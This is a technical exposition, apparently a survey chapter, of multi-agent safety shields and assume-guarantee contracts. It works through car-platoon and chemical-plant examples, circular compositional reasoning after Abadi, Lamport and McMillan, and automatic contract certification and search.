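The platoon builds on an earlier model of two cars. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* sets out that model as a worked example for Uppaal Stratego, a synthesis and learning tool. The following car chooses first, without knowing what the car ahead will do. Let r be the speed of the car ahead minus the speed of the follower, and let r′ be the same difference one second later. The gap changes by the average of the two:

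d′ = d + (r + r′)/2

This trapezoidal rule is exact when both cars hold their acceleration for the whole second.

Suppose two cars both drive at 10 m/s, so r = 0. An action is safe if the follower can take it once and still recover afterward, whatever the car ahead does. For a collision, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes every second until it reverses at 10 m/s.

If the follower coasts, the car ahead drops to 8 m/s, r becomes −2, and the gap shrinks by 1 metre. From then on both cars brake. The car ahead takes nine more seconds to go from 8 to −10 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres in each of them. The follower reaches −10 m/s one second later, and the gap shrinks by another metre in that second. The gap shrinks by 1 + 9 × 2 + 1 = 20 metres in total, so coasting is safe only if the gap exceeds 20 metres.

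If the follower accelerates to 12 m/s instead, r falls to −4. The gap shrinks by 2 metres in the first second, by 4 in each of the next nine, and then by 3 and by 1 as the follower reaches the other car's reverse speed. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is more than 2 + 9 × 4 + 3 + 1 = 42 metres. Braking immediately keeps r at 0 in the worst case, so it is safe at any positive gap.

The upper limit on the gap is calculated the same way, but with the car ahead accelerating to 20 m/s. That car is at 12 m/s after the first second and takes four more seconds to reach 20. A follower that coasts for one second and then accelerates falls behind by 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 = 10 metres, so it needs a gap below 190. A follower that brakes for one second first falls behind by 2 + 4 × 4 + 3 + 1 = 22 metres, so it needs a gap below 178. A follower that accelerates immediately does not fall behind.

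Together, these thresholds give the whole mask for two cars at 10 m/s:

| Gap in metres | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | permitted | blocked | blocked |
| 21 to 42 | permitted | permitted | blocked |
| 43 to 177 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 178 to 189 | blocked | permitted | permitted |
| 190 to 199 | blocked | blocked | permitted |

No row is empty, so at this speed the follower can recover from any gap inside the limits. This is not true in general. If a car doing 20 m/s is 10 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s and both brake, the gap shrinks by exactly 10 metres and they collide within a second, so this state is outside the winning region.

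The table lists only whole metres because the update rule keeps gaps whole when the starting speeds are even numbers and the starting gaps are whole numbers. Checking the gap only once a second is safe here because, between checks, the gap goes at most half a metre beyond its value at the two checks. This happens when r changes from −2 to 2 or back. A gap of 1 metre therefore never closes, and a gap of 199 metres never reaches 200.

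The distance a follower needs grows quickly with its closing speed. If the car ahead is already reversing at 10 m/s and the follower closes on it at c m/s, the gap shrinks by c²/4 metres while the follower brakes. That is 25 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 100 metres at 20 m/s. Researchers at Aalborg University found the same quadratic growth when they computed the smallest safe distance for each closing speed. Their two-car example has no upper limit on the gap, so a car can stay safe by parking or reversing forever. In the platoon, the 200-metre limit rules this out when the car ahead keeps moving forward.

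### Avoiding the global model

The theorem defines Tᵢ using a central shield over the full system, even though the method is meant to make that shield unnecessary. The proof uses the central shield only for comparison. A designer can write a small local model directly, as long as it contains every transition in the projection of Tᵢ. Extra transitions make the resulting shield stricter but not unsafe.

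For the platoon, this small model has two cars. Brorholt and colleagues compute a single shield and reuse it for every agent by renaming the variables, because all the agents have the same observations and obligations. They do not give a general procedure for deriving such a model from the full system, so the designer has to make sure that nothing is missing from it.

The platoon shows how something could go missing. The thresholds in the table hold if the car ahead changes its speed by at most 2 m/s in a second. A car that crashes comes to a standstill, but the paper does not specify how fast. If it stops within one second, a follower coasting at 10 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, which the table permits, cannot avoid hitting it, because the gap shrinks by 5 metres in that second and would shrink by another 25 while the follower brakes.

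Car i+1 guarantees that it will not hit car i+2, which would prevent the sudden stop. But car i+1 comes later in the order, so car i's shield cannot assume that guarantee. Either car i's shield must require a longer gap, or the shields of neighbouring cars must assume each other's guarantees, which makes the contract circular.

This greatly reduces the computation needed. With even speeds and gaps in whole metres, a two-car game has 16 × 16 × 199 safe combinations of speeds and gap, or about 51,000. The central game for three cars has about 162 million, and the one for ten cars has about 5 × 10³². The times reported earlier for two agents and a 50-metre limit, 78 minutes and 3 seconds, also differ by a factor of about 1,500. With the full limit of 200 metres, computing the local shield took 6.5 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues used it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars and observed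 no safety violations when they evaluated the trained policies.

Synthesizing one shield takes six and a half seconds, however many cars join the line. If the agents all differed, each would need its own game, and the total time would grow in proportion to the number of agents, which is still far better than exponential growth. The method cannot shrink an individual game. If one agent has to observe most of the system to meet its guarantee, its local game is nearly as large as the central one.

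The theorem also covers only finite state spaces, so Brorholt and colleagues discretized both of their case studies. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems with continuous dynamics. The tool partitions the state space and solves a safety game on the parts, using simulations to approximate solutions that are hard to obtain exactly. A designer could use such a tool for the local games, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the simulations are.

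### Obligations for a chemical plant

The platoon's specification divides almost directly into one obligation per car, each covering one gap. The second case study of Brorholt and colleagues needs guarantees that do not appear in the specification. Ten production units pass liquid to one another and finally to two consumers, A and B, whose demand varies over time. Every half second, each unit's agent opens or closes the unit's three inflows, but it cannot stop liquid from flowing out. It observes only a shared timer and the volume in its own tank. An open connection carries liquid at a random rate between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second.

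The specification requires that no tank reach 50 litres and that units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, never run empty:

v₁, …, v₁₀ < 50, v₉ > 0 and v₁₀ > 0

Each agent can prevent an overflow on its own by closing its inflows, but unit 9 cannot by itself keep its tank from running empty. Its outside supplier provides at least 2.15 litres per second, while consumer A can draw up to 6.3 litres per second in total through two connections. If the other inflows fail, a full tank may run empty in about 12 seconds.

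Unit 9 needs three inflows to reliably meet the maximum demand of 6.3 litres per second. Three deliver at least 6.45 litres per second, but two may deliver as little as 4.3. Unit 9 can therefore meet its guarantee only if both units that feed it have non-empty tanks, and the same reasoning applies to those units in turn.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore require every agent to maintain 0 < vᵢ < 50. This adds eight guarantees to the specification, which did not originally require units 1 to 8 to keep liquid in their tanks. Units 1 to 3 buy from outside suppliers and rely on no other agent. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to units 9 and 10. The contract is acyclic because the liquid flows in one direction. If unit 1 depended on a return pipe from unit 9, there would be no order in which to build the shields one after another.

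Under these guarantees, each local game has only one volume to track, and a designer can work out the mask by hand. In a unit with two outgoing connections, for example, each open connection carries between 1.075 and 1.575 litres in half a second. Opening all three inflows can add 4.725 litres if nothing flows out, so the shield permits this only when the volume is below 45.275 litres. Closing all three can lower the volume by 3.15 litres, so the shield permits that only above 3.15 litres. Below that level the agent has to keep at least one inflow open, and below 1 litre it has to open all three.

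The units differ only in whether they have one or two outgoing connections, so two local shields are enough for the whole plant. Computing them took less than a second. A central shield was infeasible because the ten units have more than a billion joint actions. The number exceeds a billion whether each unit has eight settings, as three open-or-closed inflows imply, or nine, as the paper counts.

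The reported times exclude the work of writing the obligations, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand. They call finding obligations "an art" and leave automating it to future work, though they argue that natural choices often exist. Their case studies support this only for systems like the two they tested, where the physical layout suggests who should promise what and, in the plant, also suggests the order. Adalat and colleagues describe this approach as the closest precedent to their own, but their method searches for obligations automatically and does not require an order.

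## Building shields that rely on each other

In many teams, the agents cannot be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. Two robots at a doorway may each need a guarantee that the other will keep clear, and neighbouring cars may each need a guarantee that the other will not crash. The obvious argument for such a circular contract is that if every agent meets its obligation whenever the others meet theirs, then they all do. Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993) sets out a general version of this argument and warns that it is circular and not always valid.

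### Two components that copy each other

Suppose component 1 controls a bit c, component 2 controls a bit d, and each copies the other's bit. If copying takes no time, c = d at every step. Component 1 then satisfies "c is always 0 if d is always 0", and component 2 satisfies the same claim with c and d swapped. By the circular argument, both bits would always be 0. This is false, because both components also copy correctly when both bits are always 1.

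Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a version in which copying takes time. With a delay of one step and c₀ = d₀ = 0, the rules are:

cₜ₊₁ = dₜ and dₜ₊₁ = cₜ

Now both bits are always 0. A bit can become 1 only if the other bit was 1 one step earlier, so there can be no first step at which either bit is 1.

The circular argument fails for the same two components when the property is different. Component 1 satisfies "c is eventually 1 if d is eventually 1", because it copies the 1 from d to c one step later. Component 2 likewise satisfies "d is eventually 1 if c is eventually 1". But both bits start at 0 and stay at 0, so neither is ever 1.

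| Copying | Claim that each component satisfies | Joint conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | My bit is always 0 if yours is | Both bits are always 0 | No, both may be 1 |
| One step late, starting at 0 | My bit is always 0 if yours is | Both bits are always 0 | Yes |
| One step late, starting at 0 | My bit is eventually 1 if yours is | Both bits are eventually 1 | No, both stay 0 |

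"Always 0" is a safety property. Because of the delay, it can fail only if one component breaks its guarantee before the other has broken the assumption behind that guarantee. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which a component violates by never outputting 1. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

They also show that the naive circular argument can prove any claim φ, even a contradiction. If each component's assumption is the claim φ that the designer wants to prove about it, then each local proof reduces to "if φ, then φ", which is true of any component.

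### A sound rule for safety promises

The delayed version works because each bit stays at 0 for at least one step longer than the other has. Abadi and Lamport turn this into a definition. For safety properties E and M, E ▷ M means that, for every k ≥ 0, if E holds for the first k states, then M holds for the first k + 1. When k = 0, there is nothing to assume, so M must hold in the first state.

Now take a contract ⟨φ1, …, φn⟩ of safety obligations, and suppose that each agent i satisfies

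(all φj with j ≠ i) ▷ φi

Induction over time shows that the agents together keep every obligation:

1. Every obligation holds in the first state, by the case k = 0.
2. If every obligation holds for the first k states, each agent's assumption has held for k states, so each agent's own obligation holds for k + 1.

It follows that no obligation ever has a bad prefix, and a safety property without a bad prefix holds on the whole trace.

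Abadi and Lamport trace this kind of theorem back to Misra and Chandy, who proved one in 1981 for the safety properties of processes that exchange messages. Their theorem also allows liveness in the guarantees, but every assumption must follow from the safety parts of the guarantees alone. Robot 1 can guarantee that it will eventually reach its goal, but robot 2 cannot use that guarantee to prove its own. They report that Stark, who wrote his specifications as plain implications in 1985, had to forbid circularity altogether.

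Plain implication is weaker than ▷. As Abadi and Lamport point out, it accepts a system that breaks its guarantee first if the environment breaks its assumption later. They argue that no real system could exploit this, since it would have to predict what the environment will do. The earlier system that never grants a request is an exception, because it leaves the environment no way to avoid breaking its assumption and so can predict that it will. The stronger condition rejects that system, because the first missing grant comes before the environment has broken its assumption.

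A condition between the two requires M to hold at least as long as E, but not longer than E. Instantaneous copying meets this condition, since both bits can change from 0 to 1 in the same step. Abadi and Lamport prove that this weaker condition is enough if no single step can break both promises. Components that take turns usually satisfy this requirement, but agents in a shared environment often act at the same moment, so a shield designer cannot assume it holds.

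Abadi and Lamport's example of a useful circular proof is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a while a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b while b is larger. In a more detailed version, each process first reads the other's number and subtracts it in a later step, so the result is wrong if the number changes in between. The first process therefore relies on b not changing while a is larger, and the second relies on a not changing while b is larger. They check each assumption against the simple specifications of the processes, not the detailed programs. Similarly, a shield designer can check what one agent assumes against the other agents' obligations, without knowing their masks or policies.

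### The platoon's missing promise

Induction over time also removes a limitation of the ordered method in the platoon example of Brorholt and colleagues. Car i's shield could not rule out that the car ahead crashes and stops suddenly, because the guarantee that the car ahead won't crash comes later in the order. Under a circular contract, neighbouring cars can rely on each other's guarantees.

If every pair of neighbouring cars starts in the winning region of the two-car game, no cars in the line ever crash. Until a first crash, no car would have stopped suddenly, so every car would have moved as the two-car game allows. In that game, the mask of the car behind prevents a crash, so a first crash cannot happen. Coasting at 10 m/s, 25 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, is therefore safe after all.

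The designer still only has to solve the two-car game. Circular reliance alone does not require computing the shields jointly, as long as one agent's breach has to happen before it can affect another agent. The designer must compute them jointly when the agents' choices within a single step depend on each other.

### Promises about what eventually happens

Liveness promises can also support one another if each depends only on promises that fell due earlier. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) demonstrates this on Tomasulo's algorithm, which processors use to execute instructions out of order. An instruction waits in a slot, called a reservation station, for its operands, which are the results of other instructions. The proof that operands eventually arrive therefore assumes that instructions eventually finish, and the proof that instructions finish assumes that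 operands arrive.

McMillan proves claims of the form G p, where p may itself contain "eventually". An example of p is "if an instruction is waiting now, it eventually finishes". The induction runs over the time at which the instruction is waiting, not the time at which it finishes. For each p, the designer chooses two sets of claims:

- Δp contains the claims that the proof of p may assume at all earlier steps. Any claim may be in this set, even p itself.
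- Θp contains the members of Δp that the proof may also assume at the current step. All of them must come before p in a fixed order that has no infinite descending chain.

With U for "until", the designer then checks this formula for every p:

¬(Δp U (Θp ∧ ¬p))

The check for p rules out any step at which p fails even though Θp holds there and Δp held at every earlier step. If all the checks succeed, G p holds for every p. To see why, suppose some claim fails. Take the earliest step at which one fails, and let p be a claim that fails there with no other failing claim before it in the order. Everything in Δp held at every earlier step, and everything in Θp holds at this step, so the check for p guarantees that p holds there too, which is a contradiction.

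The theorem as printed swaps the two sets in its side conditions, although McMillan's explanation gives them correctly. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) independently verified the rule's soundness with the theorem prover PVS.

The rule correctly rejects the claim that the copied bits are eventually 1. Step 0 has no earlier steps to rely on, and the fixed order lets at most one of the two claims rely on the other at the same step. One component would therefore have to show on its own that its bit eventually becomes 1, which neither component can do.

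In the processor, an instruction that produces an operand always enters at least one step before the instruction that uses it. McMillan can therefore assume that results arrive for instructions that entered up to step t − 1 when he proves that operands arrive for an instruction entering at step t. The reverse dependency needs no delay, because one delay is enough to break each cycle. The proof covers any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. It required five automatic checks with at most 20 state variables each, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a 1990s desktop processor. McMillan also assumed that the circuits that select the next instruction selected fairly among all instructions.

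A similar argument could show that every robot arriving at a doorway eventually gets through, if each robot waits only for robots that arrived before it. The argument correctly fails when two robots arrive together and each waits for the other, since neither would get through. Although McMillan's rule can prove such a guarantee, an action mask still cannot enforce it.

### What a failed circular proof means

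A circular proof can fail even when the team is safe, sometimes because the contract leaves out a fact that the proof needs. Suppose the specification for the delayed copying example covers only c, and the contract has component 1 guarantee that c is always 0 while component 2 guarantees nothing. The proof fails because component 1 would copy a 1 if d were ever 1. Adding the guarantee that d is always 0 repairs the contract. The chemical plant example likewise needed guarantees that were not in its specification.

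Other failures are due to the proof rule. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning that some true properties of a combined system cannot be proved with them. They also gave a circular rule that is both sound and complete, and showed how to convert its proofs efficiently into non-circular proofs and back. Maier (2003) proved the claim in his title, *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*. Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is both, so it must lie outside the class of rules that Maier counts as compositional.

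The conversion result does not show that every circular contract for shields has an acyclic equivalent, so designers may still need circular contracts. The result concerns components that are already finished, and the converted proof may use different intermediate claims. A shield has to enforce its obligation with one agent's actions and observations, so a claim that works in a proof may be useless as an obligation.

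### Certifying the whole contract at once

Adalat and colleagues handle circular contracts, including those where agents depend on each other within a single step, by checking all the obligations in one game. Let S be the set of environment states and φ1, …, φn the obligations. The construction has five steps.

1. **Compile the obligations.** Each φi becomes a monitor with a finite set of states Qi. When the monitor detects a bad prefix, it enters a bad state and never leaves.

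2. **Combine the monitors with the environment.** A state of the combined game, the contract product, is a tuple x = (s, q1, …, qn) of an environment state and one state per monitor. For a joint action a, Post(x, a) contains every product state that could come next. As in an ordinary safety game, a successor counts if it has any positive probability.

3. **Restrict attention to rectangles.** An action rectangle at x is a product R = R1 × … × Rn, where Ri is a non-empty set of actions available to agent i. It consists of one independent mask per agent. A rectangle is closed in a set W of product states if every joint action in it leads only to states in W.

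4. **Eliminate losing states.** Starting from the set W₀ of all product states, the algorithm repeats

   Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no monitor in x is in a bad state, and some rectangle at x is closed in Wₖ }

   until nothing changes. The result is the greatest fixed point, Win.

5. **Hand out the masks.** For each state in Win, the algorithm picks one rectangle that is closed in Win and gives each agent its own factor Ri as its mask.

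Any closed rectangle is safe, so the choice in the last step affects only which actions the agents may take. Adalat and colleagues choose the rectangle with the largest total number of permitted local actions. They break ties by the number of joint actions and then by a fixed ordering of the masks. None of these criteria depends on the reward.

A contract is certified if it meets two conditions:

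- The obligations together entail the team's specification Φ.
- The initial product state is in Win.

Both conditions are necessary. The contract ⟨true, true⟩ fails the first because its promises are too weak. The contract ⟨true, false⟩ passes the first, since a contradiction entails everything, but fails the second because its second monitor starts in a bad state. Without the second condition, the naive circular argument could prove anything.

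### Why the joint certificate is sound

The circular soundness theorem of Adalat and colleagues states that if a contract is certified and every agent always chooses from its mask, the team keeps every obligation and therefore satisfies Φ. The proof is another induction over time.

The play starts in Win by the second condition. Suppose it is in Win at step t. Each agent picks an action from its own mask, so the joint action lies in the chosen rectangle. That rectangle is closed in Win, so every possible next state is also in Win. By induction, the play stays in Win. No state in Win has a monitor in a bad state, so no prefix of the play is bad for any obligation. All the obligations therefore hold, and by the first condition so does Φ.

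Abadi and Lamport's rule has a separate premise for each agent, which that agent must satisfy alone. Here, a single check on the whole team covers the step from t to t + 1. The algorithm does not need to assume one agent's obligation to prove another's, because it keeps only states from which the team can preserve all the obligations together.

Like every shield guarantee, the theorem depends on the model. Adalat and colleagues use a finite abstraction of the environment, which must preserve the truth of every proposition in the formulas and all the possible next states that matter to the monitors. The theorem also depends on every agent following its mask. The masks are defined only inside Win, so if one agent's shield fails and the play leaves that set, the other shields have no masks to apply. But under an acyclic contract, a failure of agent i's shield leaves the obligations of agents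 1 to i − 1 intact.

### The construction on the 0/1 example

In the 0/1 example with Φ = G ¬(p1 ∧ p2) and the contract ⟨true, G ¬p2⟩, only agent 2 makes a promise. The monitors read facts about the current state, so the state must record the agents' last choices. This gives five environment states, one for the start and one for each pair of choices.

Agent 1's monitor has a single state, since the obligation "true" can't be broken. Agent 2's monitor has two, "kept" and "broken", and moves to "broken" when it reads p2. The product therefore has 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 states. The first round of elimination discards the five in which agent 2's monitor is in the state "broken". From each of the five that remain, the joint actions have these effects:

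| Joint action | Agent 2's monitor afterwards | Next state still in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | kept | yes |
| (1,0) | kept | yes |
| (0,1) | broken | no |
| (1,1) | broken | no |

The rectangle {0,1} × {0} is closed, so the second round discards nothing and the elimination stops. The start state is in Win and G ¬p2 entails Φ, so the contract is certified. The chosen rectangle is also the largest closed one. Agent 1's mask is {0,1} and agent 2's is {0}, so the best outcome, (1,0), is available.

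This contract is acyclic because agent 2 can keep its promise without relying on agent 1. A contract in which both agents promise Φ is circular. It leaves three safe joint actions, and the rectangles {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1} tie for the largest safe rectangle. The fixed ordering of masks breaks the tie and may exclude (1,0). An explicit promise from agent 2 adds no safety here, but it makes the construction choose the rectangle with the better outcome.

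The rule that an even number of agents must pick 1 shows what the joint check adds. With two agents, Φ is G(p1 ↔ p2), and both agents promise it. Neither can satisfy the condition of Abadi and Lamport, because neither can tell what the other will pick now, even if the other has kept its promise so far. The joint game has two closed rectangles in every state of Win, {0} × {0} and {1} × {1}, and the algorithm selects one of them. Both shields must come from the same selection. If separate teams built agent 1's shield from {0} × {0} and agent 2's from {1} × {1}, the agents would violate Φ at once.

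A single joint action is a rectangle with one action in each mask. So Win contains every state from which a central controller could keep all the obligations. Restricting the shields to rectangles therefore doesn't shrink the winning region, but it can reduce the choice of actions inside it. In the extreme case, each agent has only one permitted action in a state and has nothing to learn there.

The benchmarks of Adalat and colleagues show both uses of the construction. In the RWARE warehouse, where robots' safe moves depend on each other within a single step, no retained contract was stricter than the team's specification, so the benefit came from choosing compatible masks jointly rather than from extra promises. In Pressure Plate, the two door-holders promise not to leave their plates before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner promises to keep a way back open. The holders' promises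 do not appear to depend on the runner, so an ordered method might also have handled this contract.

### What each agent must know to apply its mask

The construction assigns a mask to each product state, which includes the whole environment and every monitor. An agent may observe only part of this state, so Adalat and colleagues define a further condition, local mask identifiability. It holds for agent i if the contract in force and the agent's own observation history always determine the agent's current mask. An agent that satisfies this condition can apply its shield without communicating at run time.

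The agent does not have to work out the full state or the other agents' masks. This condition is less demanding than the one in Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method, which requires that every agent can track the state of the shared shield. In the 0/1 example, the condition holds trivially because the masks never change. It also holds whenever every agent sees the full environment state, since each agent can then run all the monitors itself.

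Suppose instead that only robot 1 can see whether someone is standing behind a door. Robot 2's mask is {wait} if someone is there and {wait, enter} if not. Robot 2 observes the same thing in both cases, so it cannot tell which mask applies. The designer can fix this by giving robot 2 the mask {wait} in both cases, because any rectangle inside a closed one is also closed. This works only if the two masks share an action. If safety requires "left" in one case and "right" in the other, robot 2 needs a better sensor or a message from robot 1.

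The soundness theorem does not list identifiability as a condition, and the published certification algorithm does not test for it. For a finite product and fixed masks, a designer can test for it by exploring pairs of runs that look the same to agent i and checking that that agent's masks agree on both runs. Finding masks that suit every agent's observations is harder. As noted earlier, synthesis under partial information with unlimited memory is undecidable even for safety.

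In their experiments, Adalat and colleagues give each learning agent enough extra information to recover its mask. A simulator can easily supply this information, but a physical robot would have to get it from its own sensors and memory.

### The cost of a joint fixed point

The masks are local, but computing them requires a product that includes the same joint state space that makes central shields infeasible. The product multiplies the size of that space by the sizes of the monitors, and each candidate contract needs its own product.

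Searching over rectangles adds computation. An agent with five moves has 31 non-empty masks, so two agents have 961 rectangles per state, three have 29,791, and ten have about 8 × 10¹⁴. An implementation can skip most of this search during the elimination, because a state survives exactly when it has at least one safe joint action. It still has to search for a large rectangle when it picks the masks.

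The default benchmarks are correspondingly small. Five of the six have two controlled agents, and Pressure Plate has three. The difference in scale is clearest in the car platoon, which Adalat and colleagues adapted from Brorholt and colleagues:

| | Joint fixed point | Ordered method |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled cars | 2 | 9 |
| Range of speeds | 0 to 2 | −10 to 20 |
| Upper limit on each gap | 20 | 200 |
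| Cars in the game that the algorithm solves | 3 | 2 |
| Safe combinations of speeds and gaps in that game | about 2,900 | about 51,000 |

The counts in the last row assume even speeds and whole-number gaps, and leave out monitors, damage and step counters. With the same simplifications, the joint game for ten cars would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations. The ordered method's game would stay the same size, because it never includes more than two cars.

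Adalat and colleagues report that training with contract shields takes about as long as training with ordinary local shields, but those times exclude certifying the contracts beforehand. Their results therefore show that joint certification is feasible for two or three agents in small environments, but don't measure how its running time grows.

When only some of the reliance is circular, a designer could limit the computation by grouping agents that depend on one another. Each group would have its own joint game, and the groups could be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. McMillan's proof tool already organizes claims this way, applying the circular rule only within groups of mutually dependent claims. Neither Adalat and colleagues nor Brorholt and colleagues tried this for shields, and it would not help a team in which every agent depends on every other within the same step.

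## Finding contracts that nobody wrote down

The joint certification described above requires an existing contract. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, which was manageable for a line of cars and a plant where liquid flows one way. Many teams of agents have no such layout to suggest who should promise what. A program can produce the promises in three ways. It can list candidate contracts and test each one. It can take a game that an agent loses and work out what help the agent would need to win. Or it can let two agents exchange such requests for help until the requests are compatible.

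### Listing candidates and testing them

Adalat and colleagues find contracts by enumerating candidates. The designer supplies each agent's local alphabet and a limit on how deeply formulas may nest, which makes each agent's set of possible obligations finite. A candidate contract assigns each agent one obligation from its set. The program keeps each candidate that passes the two certification tests described earlier, first entailment of the team's specification Φ and then the joint game. If none passes, it reports failure.

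The entailment check uses only the formulas and ignores the environment. It fails if some sequence of truth values satisfies every obligation but violates Φ, even if that sequence is physically impossible. Suppose a contract requires every car in a platoon to brake early enough that no two cars can ever touch. Logic alone does not connect braking with gaps, so "the car brakes early" does not entail "the gap stays safe", and the check rejects a contract that would keep the cars apart. In practice, a contract passes only if it contains the team's specification in some form, for example by also requiring each car to keep its own gap safe.

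In the experiments, Adalat and colleagues set the nesting bound to 2, counting a bare proposition as 1. This bound allows G p but not G(p → X q), so the program cannot generate the earlier promise to leave a doorway within three steps unless the designer adds a proposition for it. Each agent could combine at most two formulas. The program tried "always" formulas before "next" formulas and stopped at a preset number of candidates.

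Three of the benchmarks are new here. In Connector, agents draw paths across a grid and must keep off each other's reserved routes. In Flatland, trains must not deadlock on a single track. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must lift a food item together, and a failed attempt counts as a violation.

| Benchmark | Preset limit | Candidates considered | Certified | Stricter than Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
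| Car Platoon | 12,000 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | 4,096 | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | 4,096 | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,096 | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| RWARE | 12,000 | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Pressure Plate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The search certified about one candidate in 545 for the platoon and about one in ten for Level-Based Foraging. It apparently ran to the end only in RWARE, since every other candidate count is just above its limit. In RWARE, each robot's alphabet has a single proposition, that the robot has yielded in the queue. The RWARE count fits eight possible formulas per robot, of which a robot may promise none, one or two. That gives 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 options per robot and 37² = 1,369 contracts for two robots. Three such robots would have 50,653 contracts, and ten would have about 5 × 10¹⁵.

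The table lists only six of the 847 certified contracts as stricter than Φ. The rest are logically equivalent to Φ, so they leave the same joint actions safe after every history, and the construction gives them the same masks. The high counts come from the three benchmarks in which each agent's alphabet includes the propositions about every agent that make up Φ. There, either train can be assigned the guarantee that neither will deadlock, and the program counts each assignment as a separate contract. The number of certified contracts is therefore a poor measure of how much choice the search gives the learning agents.

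The search also depends on vocabulary that the designers supplied. Flatland's alphabets include propositions of the form "train 1 yields to train 2", and Level-Based Foraging has one for following the cooperative loading protocol. These propositions already describe promises that agents could make. The program selects which promises to adopt and which agents should make them, but it cannot find a form of cooperation for which the designers provided no proposition.

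A failed search is weak evidence that no suitable contract exists, because one may lie beyond the nesting bound, beyond the limit on candidates, or outside the alphabets.

### Holding the doors in Pressure Plate

The clearest example of a contract that changes what a team can do is the one for Pressure Plate. Two holders and a runner share a grid of 7 by 4 cells with two doors, and door k is open only while holder k stands on plate k. For each door, let Iₖ mean that the runner is in the doorway, Aₖ that it is past the door, and Bₖ that an open route leads back to the near side. Let Z mean that the team has reached the goal. The specification requires a way back until then:

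Φ = G((¬Z ∧ (I₀ ∨ A₀)) → B₀) ∧ G((¬Z ∧ (I₁ ∨ A₁)) → B₁)

Let Hₖ mean that holder k has not abandoned plate k before the goal. The contract is then

⟨G H₀, G H₁, Φ⟩

The promises entail Φ because the runner's promise is Φ itself. The runner cannot keep that promise alone, because a holder may step off its plate. Under the contract, once holder 0 is on its plate, its mask allows only actions that keep it there. The runner's mask can then allow it to enter door 0, and later door 1 in the same way. After the team reaches the goal, the holders may leave.

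The contract doesn't require the holders to walk to their plates. That would be a liveness promise, so Adalat and colleagues instead reward holders for approaching their plates.

The holders' promises are not strictly necessary for safety. The contract ⟨true, true, Φ⟩ would also pass certification, because weaker obligations can only enlarge the winning region. The joint game would then keep the holders in place once the runner was past a door, but the runner might never get past one. Suppose the runner stands in front of open door 0 and only one of holder 0's five actions keeps it on the plate. The construction can allow all five of the runner's actions and only that one of the holder's, for a total of six. Or it can allow all five of the holder's actions and block only the runner's step into the doorway, for a total of nine. It chooses the larger total, so the runner stays outside. The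 promise G H₀ rules out the second option, because a free holder could then break its own obligation. As in the 0/1 example, the extra promise leads the construction to choose more useful masks.

The preset limit for this benchmark was one candidate, so the contract comes more from the designers' choice of the proposition Hₖ than from the search.

### Working out what a losing agent needs

A second approach starts from a game that the agent loses and computes a restriction on the other player under which the agent would win, so it needs no list of candidate promises. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) take an unrealizable specification φ and look for an assumption ψ that makes ψ → φ realizable. The environment must be able to satisfy ψ by itself, as in the role-swapping test described earlier, and ψ should restrict the environment as little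 as possible.

This last requirement has no unique answer in general. In one of their examples, the system controls a signal `out`, the environment controls `in1` and `in2`, and the specification is

(out U in1) ∨ (¬out U in2)

The system must hold its signal high until `in1` arrives or low until `in2` arrives. The assumption "`in1` eventually arrives" is enough, and so is "`in2` eventually arrives". The weaker assumption that at least one of them eventually arrives is not enough, because it does not determine whether the system should hold its signal high or low. So there is no weakest sufficient assumption.

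Chatterjee and colleagues therefore restrict the moves in the game graph, where each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge. They compute the cooperative winning region, the set of vertices from which the two players could satisfy φ by working together. The safety part of the assumption forbids every environment edge that leaves this region. They prove that this is the smallest set of forbidden edges that protects the safety part of φ without excluding any play that satisfies it. An algorithm finds the set in polynomial time.

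For the liveness part, they mark some of the environment's edges as fair. If the play visits the start of a fair edge infinitely often, the environment must take that edge infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair edges is NP-hard, so their algorithm marks all the environment's edges and then unmarks them one at a time, as long as the system can still win. It stops when no single edge can be unmarked, so the resulting set is minimal but not necessarily the smallest.

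Each removal requires testing whether the remaining set is sufficient. Chatterjee and colleagues do this by making the environment's choice at fair edges partly random, because a random choice repeated forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1. The test takes quadratic time if the goal is to visit some set of vertices infinitely often.

The assumptions found by Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm can be hard to read. In their main example, a system must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything in the step after a cancellation or a grant. If the environment cancels at every step, the system cannot meet this requirement. The algorithm found an assumption that made synthesis possible, but Chatterjee and colleagues could express it only as an automaton, not as a temporal formula. A designer would have to work out what such an assumption means before using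 it as an obligation for another agent.

### Assumptions that leave the other agent room

A small assumption is not always a good request to make of another agent. If the other agent has its own goal, an assumption that singles out one way of helping may rule out the only way compatible with that goal. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, therefore replace minimality with a different condition. They want assumptions with three properties:

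- An assumption is sufficient if the agent can win from every vertex of the cooperative winning region whenever the other player obeys it.
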